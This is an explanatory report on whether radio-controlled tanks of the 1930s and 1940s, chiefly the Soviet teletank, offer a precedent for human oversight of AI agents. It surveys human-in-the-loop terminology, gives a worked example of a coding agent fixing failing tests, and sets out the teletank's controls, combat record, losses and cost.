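# Remote-Controlled Tanks and Human Oversight of AI Agents: Do the Soviet Teletank and the British Black Prince Offer a Precedent?

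## What does it mean to keep a human in the loop?

In the 1930s the Soviet Union built teletanks, light tanks that ran with nobody inside. An operator in a separate control tank drove each one by radio from 500 to 1,500 metres away. In 1941 Britain built a single radio-controlled Matilda II infantry tank and called it the Black Prince. A person chose the movements of these tanks from a distance.

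In an AI agent, an AI model pursues a task by choosing and carrying out a series of actions, often with no instructions after the first. The usual advice for managing the risks is to keep a "human in the loop". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) finds this advice in fields from healthcare to business, and adds that the presence of an overseer does not make the oversight reliable. The radio-controlled tanks did nothing without a distant operator, so they had a human in the loop in the fullest sense and look like a possible precedent. Whether they can teach anyone how to oversee software that acts by itself depends partly on what the loop is and where the person is in it.

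The Teletank and the Black Prince were both controlled by radio, unlike cable-controlled vehicles such as the German Goliath of 1942, a small tracked carrier of explosives. The British used the name Black Prince for two tanks. The Nevington War Museum lists the 1941 Black Prince as the radio-control version of the Matilda. The other, the A43, was a heavy infantry tank that Vauxhall developed from the Churchill. It weighed about 50 tons and had a crew of five, and its six prototypes began to appear in May 1945. Any description that gives the Black Prince a 17-pounder gun is about the A43.

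### The control loop

A control loop is a cycle of four steps: sense, decide, act, and observe the result. If a vehicle is crossing a field towards a ditch, someone or something has to detect the ditch, choose whether to stop, turn or cross, work the brakes or steering, and then check what happened. That check informs the next decision. If the tracks slide on mud, the vehicle is still moving towards the ditch, and the cycle has to run again. Engineers call this a closed loop. An open-loop machine runs through a fixed sequence without checking, so it will drive into the ditch if the field is ten metres shorter than its builders assumed.

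The loop also takes time. At 18 kilometres an hour, a vehicle covers five metres every second. If detecting the ditch, deciding to brake and applying the brakes take two seconds in total, the vehicle travels ten metres before it begins to slow.

People can take part in this cycle in several ways:

| Arrangement | What happens at the ditch | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | The person sees the ditch, decides to turn and sends the command. The vehicle turns. | The vehicle continues on its last command, or stops if its builders provided for that. |
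| Supervisory control | The person has set a goal, such as a barn on the far side. The vehicle finds the ditch and steers round it. The person checks progress and takes over when necessary. | The vehicle continues towards the barn. |
| Human in the loop | The vehicle finds the ditch, works out a way round, stops and asks for approval. | The vehicle waits. |
| Human on the loop | The vehicle finds a way round and takes it. The person watches and can stop it. | The vehicle goes round. |
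| Human out of the loop | The vehicle finds a way round and takes it. Nobody can intervene. | The vehicle goes round. |

In teleoperation, the machine performs only the third step, the action. The person senses, decides and checks for every movement. The operator of an early radio tank had to see a ditch from another vehicle, because the radio link carried commands to the tank but no picture back.

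Supervisory control splits the work into two loops. A computer on the machine runs a fast inner loop that keeps the vehicle out of ditches, and a person runs a slower outer loop, checking from time to time whether the vehicle is still heading for its destination. SUPERMAN, an experimental system at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the late 1970s, controlled a remote arm this way. The operator could store a short program for taking a nut off a bolt: grip the nut, give it half a turn, pull outwards, and measure the resistance. If the force was above a set limit, the nut was still on the thread, and the arm let go and repeated the turn. If the force was below the limit, the nut was free. The operator didn't have to command each turn, but could take back control at any moment by pulling the control stick or pressing a stop button.

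The last column of the table shows what happens when the person doesn't respond: the machine stops if the human is in the loop and proceeds if the human is on the loop. Requiring approval leaves the vehicle standing at every obstacle until somebody answers, while relying on a veto gives the watcher limited time to use it. If the vehicle takes a bad route eight metres short of the ditch, at the speed given above, a watcher who needs two seconds to notice and press the button will be too late.

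These arrangements can overlap in one machine. A person may supervise the whole journey, watch the steering with a hand on the stop button, and have to approve any attempt to cross water.

### Where the terms come from

The idea that automation comes in degrees goes back to work on remote-controlled undersea vehicles. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people at the surface could operate submersibles and their mechanical arms, focusing on supervisory control of partly autonomous machines. Divers were reaching the limits of depth and safety, and nobody knew how to build a fully autonomous robot for jobs that were different each time. Adding a modest computer to a remote-controlled vehicle and leaving the planning to a person seemed the reliable option.

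Sheridan and Verplank proposed ten levels of automation. At the lowest, the person does the whole job until handing it to the computer to carry out. At the highest, the computer decides whether to do the job, does it, and decides whether to tell anyone. The middle levels are the ones that bear on oversight. At the fifth, the computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves. At the sixth, it selects an action and informs the person in time to stop it. These two levels roughly match what later writers call "in the loop" and "on the loop."

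Sheridan's later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, explains that the levels were a response to the popular view at the time that a system was either automated or not. Critics objected that the scale gave designers no guidance. Sheridan concedes this but adds that the original report was never meant to give any. Many later scales descend from this one. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them from the undersea report through the levels of driving automation to the autonomy levels that researchers now propose for AI agents. But Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, note that different writers' levels rarely match, and that a 2012 report of the US Defense Science Board abandoned the concept for that reason.

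The phrase "human in the loop" is older than the scale. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, finds it in a report for NASA, Pedelty's *A Review of the Field of Artificial Intelligence and Its Possible Applications* (1965). Pedelty divided control systems roughly into only two kinds: closed-loop systems without a human in the loop and systems with one.

The third position came to prominence in the debate on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) described three categories of robotic weapon. A human-in-the-loop weapon can select targets and deliver force only with a human command. A human-on-the-loop weapon can do both under the oversight of an operator who can override it. A human-out-of-the-loop weapon needs no human input. The US Air Force had already used the middle term, and the report quoted its expectation that people would increasingly be "on the loop",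 monitoring the execution of certain decisions. According to Human Rights Watch (2013), the counterpart to the on-the-loop weapon in the Pentagon's 2012 directive on the subject is the "human-supervised autonomous weapon system".

Scharre and Horowitz distinguish three relationships between humans and machines, and their definitions also apply to unarmed machines. With a human in the loop, the machine performs a function for some time, then stops and waits for human input before continuing. With a human on the loop, the machine can perform the whole function itself while a person monitors it and can intervene if something goes wrong. With a human out of the loop, nobody can intervene. These categories don't depend on how intelligent the machine is, so a land mine has its human out of the loop, as does a toaster once it is running.

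The categories can be hard to separate in practice. Human Rights Watch counted some weapons with a human on the loop as fully autonomous because the supervision was so limited. One of its examples of weak supervision was C-RAM, an American gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. Its operator has about half a second to use a veto.

### Which loop?

DiNapoli, an army lawyer, argues that the US Department of Defense should stop using the loop to judge AI systems, mainly because whether a human is in the loop depends on how one draws it. DiNapoli's example is a car with adaptive cruise control, which adjusts speed to avoid obstructions. The driver is in the loop if the loop is driving the car, including the decision to switch the system on and off, but on the loop if it covers only the control of speed and distance.

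The same problem arises with the vehicle at the ditch. It moved only because someone sent it to the barn, so we could fairly say that person is in the loop of the journey. But that person may have had no part in the loop that dealt with the ditch. Even specialists disagree about how much an initial order counts. DiNapoli cites Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former secretary general of NATO, as holding that a human who only gives the initial order is out of the loop.

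DiNapoli's second objection is that the phrase sets no standard for the quality of the human's involvement. A person who approves every route without looking at the map is as much in the loop as one who studies it. For decisions about targets, DiNapoli would replace the phrase with a requirement of "meaningful human control" at several stages of a system's development and use.

Loose use of the phrase has misled people about the actual rules. Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that no US policy requires a human in the loop for autonomous weapons, although officials often refer to one. Such a requirement does exist for nuclear weapons. A 2024 White House framework forbids agencies to use AI to remove a human "in the loop" from actions critical to the president's decisions on nuclear use.

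Scharre and Horowitz's more modest remedy is to name the task that is autonomous. An "autonomous car" may drive itself from one place to another while a person still chooses the destination, so it is autonomous only in some functions. On this approach, anyone who says "there is a human in the loop" also needs to say which step has to wait for the human. In the radio-controlled tanks, every movement had to wait, while for AI agents the step varies.

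### What an AI agent does

There is no standard definition of an AI agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) shows that even the leading companies stress different things. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic stresses that the language model directs its own process and tool use. This vagueness has practical effects. Lassiter and Bent cite a study in which some users misunderstood when they needed to take over from an agent.

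*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an AI agent broadly, as a software system that includes one or more AI models, operates within an environment and takes actions in it. This report defines an AI agent a little more narrowly, as an AI model that pursues a task by choosing and carrying out a series of actions with software tools or machines. This definition excludes chatbots that only answer in text, as well as teletanks, which carried out actions but did not choose them.

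A short run of a programming agent makes this concrete. Claude Code is an agent from Anthropic that works on a programmer's own computer, and Anthropic describes a session that starts with a request to fix the failing tests in a file called auth.ts. (A test here is a small program that checks whether another program does what it should.) The run goes as follows:

1. The agent runs the tests. Three of them fail.
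2. It opens the faulty file and the file that contains the tests, and reads both.
3. It edits the faulty file and runs the tests again. All three pass.
4. It reports to the programmer that it has fixed the bug.

This example contains every part of the control loop. The agent senses by running the tests and reading the files, decides when the model chooses what to do next, acts by making the edit, and observes the result by running the tests again. Had a test still failed, the agent would normally have repeated the loop. The programmer wrote one sentence, and the agent used its tools five times. A larger job can take dozens of tool uses, and nobody lists them beforehand because each choice depends on the result of the previous action.

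Whether the programmer is in the loop or on the loop depends on the agent's settings. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* explains that the programmer can interrupt at any point and redirect the work, which places the programmer on the loop. The programmer can also have the agent ask before it edits a file. The agent then stops at the third step until the programmer answers, so the programmer is in the loop for edits but not for reading files.

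Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. They define five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator directs the work and the agent helps on request. An approver hears from the agent only when a risky step needs permission. An observer can do little more than watch. Even a very capable agent can have the lowest level of autonomy if its developers make it consult the user before each action.

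The engineers who built the radio-controlled tanks had no such scale to choose from. They had no machine that could find a ditch by itself, so a person had to do it.

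## How did the crew of one Soviet tank control another?

The operator in the control tank drove the teletank by pressing buttons. Each press sent a radio signal, and machinery inside the teletank moved the controls that a driver would have moved by hand. The Red Army accepted a pair of these tanks into service about seven years after Soviet engineers began trials.

### From the Renault to the T-26

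According to Tank Archives, a website that publishes translated Soviet documents on tanks, work on remote-controlled tanks began in 1929 and the first trials took place in February 1930. Engineers fitted a Renault FT, a French light tank of the First World War, with equipment named REKA-1 and drove it remotely for 16 minutes. In March and April they tried another set, MOST-1, on a T-18. Tank Archives' *T-18* (2020) records that the T-18 was the first tank the Soviet Union mass-produced, and that it weighed 5.9 tons and had a top speed of 15.5 km/h.

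Other accounts differ on nearly every detail of these trials. *Teletank*, an undated web history, and The National Interest's *Russia Tried to Conquer Finland with Flamethrower Robot Tanks* both date the Renault tests to 1929, perhaps because the work as a whole started that year. The National Interest article also puts MOST-1 on the Renault instead of the T-18. War History Online's *Early Drones*, a popular account with several errors, says the Renault was controlled through a long wire.

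Sources also disagree on whether MOST-1 had three commands or four. An editor's note to *The Teletank*, an interview with a former teletank soldier, dates the T-18 test to 23 March 1930 and gives the number as three. The National Interest also gives three: stop, turn left and turn right. *Teletank* gives four, which seem to be left, right, and engaging and disengaging the main clutch to start and stop the tank. Both counts could describe the same equipment if the tank moved off whenever the operator released "stop", but that is a guess.

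With so few commands, the operator could not change gear or use a weapon. In 1933 the engineers put a sixteen-command system into at least seven T-18s, which became the TT-18. Its operator could change speed and direction, stop the engine, release smoke or chemicals and set off an explosive charge on board. The TT-18 responded well to commands, according to *Teletank*, but it was light, tall and narrow, so any rut could push it off course. A driver inside would have felt the tank swing and corrected it at once, but the operator had to notice the swing from hundreds of metres away and then send a correction.

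*Teletank* also mentions an improved version of MOST-1 that could steer three tanks at once, but none of the other accounts describes it. In 1933 the Red Army instead introduced the telemechanical group, in which each teletank (TT) had its own control tank (TU).

By then the T-18 was out of production, and the engineers moved to its successor, the T-26. The T-26 was heavier, held its course better, and came in a "chemical" version with a flamethrower, a weapon that suited remote control. Several institutes worked on rival equipment until May 1934, when the authorities concentrated development in the Moscow branch of Ostekhbyuro, a bureau for secret military inventions. That branch later became the research institute NII-20.

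According to minutes of a February 1935 meeting, translated in Tank Archives' *Remote Control* (2014), the Experimental Kirov Factory would design the vehicles and control panels, and a telemechanics institute would make the electromechanical parts. They promised to finish by 1 July 1935. The agreement also covered the T-46, a newer tank, and according to Tank Archives, the army was still ordering T-46 teletank prototypes in June 1936. A 1941 list of completed prototypes by Korobkov and Demyanenko, two officers of the army's tank directorate, does not include the T-46.

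Korobkov and Demyanenko's report, translated in Tank Archives' *Teletank Development* (2017), is the best record of how the teletank was adopted and produced. By 1935 a commission had compared three experimental T-26 teletanks and chosen NII-20's. The Red Army accepted it into service on 25 February 1937, by which time units already had most of the first batch. Factory 192 produced 35 groups in 1936–37 and another 30, with slightly modernised equipment, in 1938–39, for a total of 65 groups, or 130 tanks. Popular accounts give other totals. *Robotnik!* (Yudo and Lister, 2013), which relied on machine translations of Russian sources, gives 33 groups. Korobkov and Demyanenko's figure is safer because they worked for the directorate responsible for these tanks.

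### From a button to a lever

The fullest description of the controls comes from Viktor Shcherbitsky, the soldier interviewed in *The Teletank*. He was speaking from memory decades later, and his dates seem inconsistent. He says he served with teletanks at the beginning of 1939, but also that the officers who trained him had experience of the war with Finland, which began that November. However, he had worked at a power station before joining the army and remembered the electrical equipment in detail.

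Suppose the operator wants the teletank to turn left. Shcherbitsky's account, filled out from Yudo and Lister, gives this sequence:

1. The operator presses the left-turn button on a panel in the control tank.
2. The control tank's transmitter sends the radio signal for that button.
3. Antennas on the teletank's turret, behind armoured glass, pick up the signal and feed it to the receiver.
4. The receiver triggers an electromechanical relay, a switch that an electromagnet opens and closes.
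5. The relay lets compressed air flow from a storage cylinder to a piston. A compressor keeps the cylinder full.
6. The piston pushes the steering lever. The left track slows down, the right track keeps driving, and the tank swings left.

Both English accounts say that the compressor filled a "balloon", probably a literal translation of the Russian *ballon*, which means "gas cylinder". Popular Science's *Tale of the Teletank* mentions hydraulics, but Shcherbitsky was clear that the system ran on air.

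He remembered a panel of around 20 buttons in rows of four, and equipment that could control sixteen functions. The first row was for weapons and the next three were for driving:

| Button | What it did, as Shcherbitsky recalled |
|---|---|
| Weapons 1 | "Ready": prepared the teletank for a combat command |
| Weapons 2 | "Fire": worked the flamethrower or released poison gas |
| Weapons 4 | "Smoke": laid a smoke screen |
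| Driving 1 | Started the engine |
| Driving 2 | Engaged first gear |
| Driving 3 to 6 | Engaged the higher gears |
| Driving 7 | Engaged reverse |
| Driving 8 and 9 | Turned the turret left or right |
| Driving 10 and 11 | Turned the tank left or right |

The sixteen buttons, in four rows of four, match the sixteen functions. Shcherbitsky listed fourteen of them, leaving out the third weapons button and the twelfth driving button. One of these was presumably "Stop", because the teletank could carry out that command. He didn't explain the remaining buttons on the panel. Firing the flamethrower seems to have taken two presses, "Ready" and then "Fire", so a single accidental press would not have set it off.

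The number of commands determines how much information a press can carry. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, and *n* bits can distinguish 2ⁿ commands. Choosing one of sixteen commands therefore takes 4 bits (16 = 2⁴). Counts for other models go as high as twenty-four, which would take about 4.6 bits (log₂ 24). An operator who pressed a sixteen-command panel once every two seconds would have sent 2 bits a second.

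That was enough to make the tank turn left, but none of the buttons on Shcherbitsky's list controlled how far it turned. The size of the turn also depended on the voltage from the generator that powered the steering circuits. The tank responded slowly when the voltage was low and made sharp, abrupt movements when it was high. Sometimes the weather also made a difference. The same button could therefore produce different turns on different days, so the operator had to watch each turn and adjust.

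The panel also had a red lamp and a switch. The lamp showed only that the panel's own circuit was working, so it could be lit even when the teletank was not responding to any command. The switch changed between two radio channels, given as HF and UHF in the English translation. When the interviewer asked whether an enemy could have jammed the signal, Shcherbitsky conceded that it could and called the second channel "not a very serious defense".

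The crews once had this trouble in training, without an enemy. The teletanks stopped responding to commands, and the soldiers replaced first the receiver and then the transmitter, but neither helped. The cause turned out to be a power line crossing the training ground. Tank Archives also reports interference from power lines in later tests by one of the teletank battalions, which supports Shcherbitsky on this point.

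Shcherbitsky's recollection that the equipment did not fail is harder to accept. The receiver used vacuum tubes, most of them glass, in a vehicle that shook violently, though engineers had mounted the whole set on springs. In Tank Archives' report of 1941, Korobkov and Demyanenko wrote that experience had shown the remote systems to be unreliable. They were writing at the time about all 65 groups, while Shcherbitsky was recalling one battalion many years later.

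The control equipment also left less room for ammunition. A regular T-26 carried 165 shells and 58 machine-gun magazines, while a control tank carried only 96 shells and 46 magazines, according to a battalion commander's report of July 1941 in Tank Archives' *Teletank Battalion* (2016). The control tank needed that ammunition because its crew had to protect the teletank with their gun as well as drive it by remote control. One of the tank commanders normally worked the control panel, but every crew member learned to use it.

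### What the operator could see

The teletank sent back no picture and, as Popular Science points out, no sound, so the operator had to watch it from up to about 1.5 kilometres behind.

At that distance the operator could see the teletank much better than the ground in front of it. Suppose the operator's eyes are 2 metres above a flat field, and a ditch 2 metres wide crosses the field 1,000 metres away. The near edge of the ditch is 2/1,000 of a radian below the horizontal and the far edge is 2/1,002, a difference of about 0.000004 radians, or 0.8 seconds of arc. A person with normal eyesight can make out details of about 60 seconds of arc, so the operator would need more than seventy times magnification to see the ditch even as a thin line. Earth piled beside the ditch might reveal it, and a slope facing the operator would make it much easier to see. The teletank was also in the way, because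 the operator was looking from behind it.

Shcherbitsky's unit spent much of its training on driving. A typical exercise had an enemy pillbox on a rise, with a ditch, a minefield and an anti-tank obstacle in front of it. Shcherbitsky said that driving even an ordinary tank over cratered ground was hard, and that doing it from a kilometre away was far harder.

NII-20 came to a harsher conclusion. In October 1943 the army's tank directorate asked about reviving teletanks, and the industrial ministry in charge of the institute refused. In its reply, translated in Tank Archives' *Teletank Revival* (2021), the ministry cited the institute's ten years of experience and said that controlling a teletank from the rear was "nearly impossible" because the crew of the control tank could not see where the teletank was going. Narrow roads, bridges, trenches and ditches all caused problems, and a teletank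 was much less mobile than a tank with a driver. The ministry wanted to keep its engineers on other work, so it had a motive to stress the faults. But its complaint about visibility fits with what Shcherbitsky said, and he was fond of the machines.

The same problem affected the weapons. A gunner needs to see the target and where the last shots landed, and the operator could rarely see either. According to The National Interest, flamethrowers, chemical sprayers and time bombs were chosen because they worked at short range and needed less aiming. The surviving TT-26 had a flamethrower with a range of 30 to 35 metres and enough fuel for 40 shots, according to Tank Archives.

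A flamethrower can be aimed roughly, but it must be close enough to its target. The operator, several hundred metres behind the teletank, had to judge whether it was 30 or 60 metres from a bunker. The engineers had not solved this problem by 1941, when Korobkov and Demyanenko listed the aiming of flamethrowers as an open issue.

### The BT-7 trials and the television set

In 1938–39 NII-20 developed a better telemechanical group around the BT-7, a faster tank. According to *Teletank*, the control equipment weighed no more than 147 kilograms, handled 17 commands, including one for self-destruction, and could run for four to six hours without a break. It had protection against noise and false commands, and the radio had a maximum range of 4,000 metres.

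In state trials in 1940, control was reliable at 1,000 metres, a quarter of that range. It is unclear whether the radio or the operator's eyesight set the limit. The more reliable link had not improved the operator's view of the target. Aimed fire from the teletank's machine gun was impossible, and firing at an area was ineffective.

The BT-7 group still passed. Korobkov and Demyanenko wrote that it was more manoeuvrable and more reliable than any existing teletank and good enough for a test batch. But they advised against building the batch, partly because of the cost and partly because the BT-7 had no chemical version, and preferred to develop simplified, removable equipment for the new T-34.

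The two officers' report proposed using television to give the operator a view. In 1941 a Red Army signals institute was to test a transmitter and a receiver with a 9 by 12 centimetre screen, both small enough to fit in a T-26's turret. The equipment would show the operator the ground around the teletank and objects within 100 to 150 metres. A tank moving at 10 km/h takes 36 to 54 seconds to cover that distance, so the operator would have had time to see an obstacle and steer round it if the picture was clear enough. The view would also have reached well beyond the flamethrower's range, and the officers hoped it would solve the aiming problem.

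Yudo and Lister say that the first experiments, around 1930, already used television cameras, which the designers dropped because the technology was too limited. Their claim is doubtful. They link it to the name "teletank", but *tele* only means "far", and the 1941 report describes television's usefulness to tank forces as still unknown. The National Interest writes that the German invasion in June 1941 interrupted the work, and the teletanks that units received never transmitted a picture.

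### When the operator lost control

The designers expected that a teletank would sometimes leave radio range. When this happened, Shcherbitsky recalled, a mechanism on board applied the "Stop" command after 30 seconds. The tank halted with its engine idling, and the control tank could then drive closer, regain contact and carry on. Stopping this way was the only thing the teletank did without an order from its operator, and Popular Science describes the rule as "the barest minimum of autonomous functionality".

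In some accounts, the engine also switched off. The difference matters a little because an idling tank can move again as soon as the next command arrives.

In the 30 seconds between losing the signal and stopping, a teletank moving at an assumed 10 km/h would travel about 83 metres, more than twice the range of its flamethrower. At the T-26's top speed of roughly 30 km/h, it would travel 250 metres. Nobody would be steering it during that time, and the operator might not know, because the tank sent nothing back and the only sign of a lost signal would be its failure to respond.

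A shorter delay would have reduced this distance but caused more unnecessary stops. A hill or interference can block a signal for a few seconds, and a teletank that halted each time would have stood still in front of enemy guns. This trade-off would explain why the designers allowed some delay, though Shcherbitsky gave no reason for choosing 30 seconds.

He described the stop only for a tank that had gone out of range. Interference is a different problem, because a receiver near a power line still picks up noise, which might keep the timer from starting or even pass for a command. The BT-7 equipment's protection against false commands suggests that the engineers knew noise could be mistaken for a command.

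A soldier could also stop a teletank by hand if it didn't respond to commands. He could run after it, open a box on its rear that gave access to the engine's choke, and stall the engine. Shcherbitsky didn't remember anyone needing to do this, although he had just described training vehicles that failed to respond to commands. A soldier on foot could catch a slow tank on a training ground, but in battle he would have had to chase it towards the enemy.

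The designers also kept the ordinary controls. Outside combat a crew drove the teletank like any other T-26, and the remote equipment did not get in the driver's way, according to Tank Archives. Near the enemy the crew climbed out and the operator took over. Shcherbitsky says the crew took the machine gun with them. The man in the turret was less comfortable than the driver because he shared the space with a 400-litre tank of flamethrower fuel. Captain Lebedev, the battalion commander, complained in a July 1941 report that teletanks had no seat and no observation device for manual control. The devices he named, the PTK and PT-1, were turret periscopes, so he probably meant the commander's place, not the driver's.

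As a last safeguard for the secret equipment, the training manual required the crew of the control tank to destroy a teletank with their own gun if the enemy tried to capture it. They could do this only if they could still see the teletank and hit it. Some models may have had explosives for the same purpose. The BT-7 version had a self-destruct command, and War History Online describes a charge of about one kilogram in the TT-18 that went off when somebody opened the hatch. Shcherbitsky knew of no such charge in the T-26 teletanks.

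## What did the teletanks achieve, and why were they given up?

The Red Army took its teletanks into three campaigns: the invasion of Poland in September 1939, the Winter War with Finland in 1939–40, and the defence against Germany in 1941. Operators drove them by radio only in Finland, and the results were small for ten years of work. The teletanks looked for mines, drew enemy fire and helped to destroy two bunkers.

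### Poland

By 1939 most of the teletanks belonged to two battalions, the 152nd and the 217th. The 152nd went to Poland with the 36th Light Tank Brigade, and its teletanks fought there with crews inside, as ordinary flamethrower tanks. In a 1941 report translated by Tank Archives, the tank-directorate officers Korobkov and Demyanenko attributed this to the nature of the fighting. According to Tank Archives' history of the one surviving teletank, the soldiers had found the equipment difficult to master.

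Both explanations may be right. Remote control suited a slow attack on a fixed position, with the operator watching from behind, and a quick advance offered few chances for such an attack. A battalion that had not mastered the equipment also had good reason to keep drivers in its tanks.

### Mines and decoys in Finland

The war with Finland seemed to suit the teletanks much better. The Mannerheim Line, a belt of bunkers, trenches, minefields and tank obstacles, crossed the Karelian Isthmus north-west of Leningrad. Viktor Shcherbitsky, the former teletank soldier, cited it as an example of the defences that one version of the teletank was meant to break.

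Accounts differ on how many battalions used radio control in Finland. Popular Science reports that the Soviets sent two battalions of teletanks, and Korobkov and Demyanenko also counted two, plus the 7th teletank company. According to Tank Archives' history, only the 217th drove its teletanks by radio, while the 152nd again fought as an ordinary tank battalion. These accounts are compatible, because the two officers did not write that both battalions had used the radio equipment. Sébastien Roblin writes in The National Interest that the 217th and the 7th company served together with the 20th Heavy Tank Brigade, so the company may have used radio control as well.

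Korobkov and Demyanenko named two jobs that the teletanks did under radio control, finding mines and "demonstrative reconnaissance", but did not describe either. A teletank had no mine detector, so it presumably found a mine by driving over it. Demonstrative reconnaissance probably meant advancing in plain view so that the Finns would open fire and reveal their guns. For both jobs, the operator only had to keep the tank moving in roughly the right direction and did not have to aim its weapons.

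These were useful jobs. Tank Archives' *NKVD on Tank Use in the Winter War. Part 1* (2015) translates a report of 5 April 1940 by the NKVD, the Soviet secret police, on how the army had handled its tanks in Finland. It lists the 20th Tank Brigade's losses in the last weeks of the war. Enemy fire accounted for 68 tanks and mines for 49. Another 12 burned, sank in swamps or stayed on the battlefield, and 55 had technical failures. Mines caused 38% of the losses that were not technical failures.

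The NKVD's inspectors were looking for faults, but their examples are specific. In mid-December the 39th Light Tank Brigade sent 62 tanks into an attack without any reconnaissance. The crews knew about one anti-tank trench but not another. According to the translation, 34 tanks returned, but that is more likely the number that didn't return, since the 5 burned, 6 stuck in a trench and 23 missing also add up to 34. Nineteen men died, 23 were wounded and 32 disappeared. An empty teletank sent ahead might have found the other trench by falling into it, with the loss of one tank.

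The same document shows why this was hard to arrange. On 5 March the 20th Brigade gave its 95th battalion ten minutes to assemble and go into battle, without giving it an objective, which the battalion's commander was supposed to learn from an infantry regiment on arrival. A telemechanical group needed more time than that, because the teletank's crew had to get out and the control tank had to find a place where the operator could see the route. Poor planning badly hurt crewed tanks in Finland, and teletanks depended on planning even more.

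### Two bunkers

The best evidence in the teletanks' favour comes from an infantry officer, Brigade Commander Yermakov of the 100th Rifle Division. On 17 April 1940, five weeks after the war ended, he spoke at a meeting of the Communist Party's Central Committee and army commanders about its lessons. He said that teletanks had helped his men, especially in destroying pillboxes 39 and 35, which were small fortified gun positions built of concrete. In the translation that accompanies *The Teletank*, he called them pillboxes "of the strongest construction" and said that they had been blown up all the same. He said the tanks had "proved themselves", but that he couldn't always use them because the ground had so many depressions and potholes.

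Yermakov did not give a date. His division attacked in the Summa area on 11 February 1940, at the start of the main Soviet offensive, according to talvisota.fi's *Battles at the Mannerheim Line in February 1940*. Popular Science also places teletanks in the fighting at Summa, so this is the likely setting of his account.

The engineers also had a version that could blow up a concrete bunker, which a flamethrower cannot do. It was a T-26 without a turret that carried explosives in an armoured box. Shcherbitsky gave the charge as 500 kilograms, and Roblin gives 660 to 1,500 pounds (about 300 to 680 kilograms). The operator drove the tank up to the bunker, released the box by radio and reversed the tank away. The fuse allowed up to fifteen minutes, enough for a tank at walking pace to back off more than a kilometre.

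It is uncertain whether this version destroyed Yermakov's two pillboxes. Shcherbitsky said his battalion had one group of these tanks and that it took part in the Finnish campaign, but he heard about the campaign from the officers who trained him. The National Interest cites the historian Steven Zaloga, who wrote a book on the T-26, as saying that the demolition tanks may never have gone into action. Yermakov claimed only that the teletanks helped, which they could have done by laying smoke or drawing fire while engineers on foot placed the explosives.

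Korobkov and Demyanenko did not mention the bunkers. Both officers wanted the army to keep developing teletanks, so they had reason to mention two destroyed bunkers if they had heard the story and believed it. But they did write that individual groups had achieved their objectives, so Yermakov's account could still be true. A few teletanks probably helped in a few attacks where the ground was good enough.

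### Six losses or forty-two?

Korobkov and Demyanenko reported that six teletanks were lost in battle. Roblin, again citing Zaloga, puts the losses at 42, six of them irrecoverable. The figures agree if the two officers counted only tanks beyond repair, and Tank Archives' history does describe the 217th's six as irreparable.

Soviet officers often used "lost" in the wider sense. The NKVD's figures for the 20th Brigade include the 55 tanks with technical failures, many of which must have gone back into service. A mine that breaks a track leaves most of the tank intact, so a unit whose job was to find mines would have had many damaged tanks but few write-offs.

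Forty-two is still a high number. The successor to the 217th had 59 teletanks and control tanks in July 1941. If the 217th was about the same size in Finland, and no tank was counted twice, roughly two-thirds of its tanks were out of action at some point. But some of the 42 may have belonged to the 7th company, and Zaloga's total is for vehicles, so it may include control tanks with soldiers inside. None of these sources gives the number of men killed, which we would need to judge whether remote control saved lives.

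Roblin blames mines, anti-tank obstacles and heavy snow for the losses, and adds that the radio equipment often failed in the cold. Obstacles and snow also stopped crewed T-26s, but the radio failures affected only the teletanks.

### The verdict of 1941

After the war with Finland, the army turned the 217th into the 51st Independent Tank Battalion, based near Moscow, and used it to test new equipment. Its results were mixed, according to Tank Archives' history, partly because the radio's range was short.

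Korobkov and Demyanenko wrote their report early in 1941 for Lieutenant-General Fedorenko, the head of the tank forces. They called the equipment in service obsolete, unreliable, complicated and expensive, and said that teletanks manoeuvred poorly under remote control. They also thought the equipment had failed so often that the army had never worked out how to fight with it, and that even the groups that succeeded in Finland had "gained no tactical experience".

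The programme was already winding down. NII-20, the institute that designed the equipment, had received no orders for prototypes in 1941 and was closing its tank laboratory. Factory 192, which made the equipment, was due to finish overhauling ten groups in March and had no work after that.

Even so, the two officers recommended carrying on. NII-20 had developed simpler equipment for the T-26, and it had passed its factory trials. The officers asked Fedorenko to speed up the next trials, order a batch in the first quarter of 1941 and re-equip both battalions. They thought the technical problems had been solved and that the battalions' main task, once re-equipped, would be to learn how to use teletanks effectively.

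This was too optimistic. By their own account, the new equipment still had weak points in its electronic encoder and decoder, which turned button presses into signals and back. No one had worked out how to aim the flamethrower either. But their recommendation is relevant to cost, because they knew the prices when they made it.

### What a pair cost

The radio equipment for one telemechanical group cost 175,000 rubles, more than the two tanks that carried it. Tank Archives puts an ordinary T-26 at 80,000 rubles, so a complete group cost 335,000 rubles, more than four ordinary T-26s.

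| Item | Rubles | Equivalent in ordinary T-26s |
|---|---|---|
| Radio equipment in service, one group | 175,000 | 2.2 |
| Two T-26s with that equipment | 335,000 | 4.2 |
| Overhaul of one group's equipment | 70,000 | 0.9 |
| New T-26 equipment of 1941, one group | 30,000–40,000 | 0.4–0.5 |
| Two T-26s with the new equipment | 190,000–200,000 | 2.4–2.5 |
| BT-7 group | 200,000 | 2.5 |

The BT-7 price must be for the equipment alone. According to Roblin, a BT-7 cost about twice as much as a T-26, so two without radio control would have cost around 320,000 rubles. The minutes of a 1935 meeting, also translated by Tank Archives, give a lower figure of 100,000 rubles, but that was the cost of the T-26 development project. Those at the meeting postponed setting a production price until they had blueprints.

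A teletank and its control tank together cost 335,000 rubles, which was a poor bargain for most purposes. The control tank could fight with its own gun, and the teletank added a flamethrower and a machine gun that its operator could not aim. Four ordinary tanks had four guns and four drivers who could see the ground. The pair made sense only where the army expected to lose the leading tank and wanted nobody in it.

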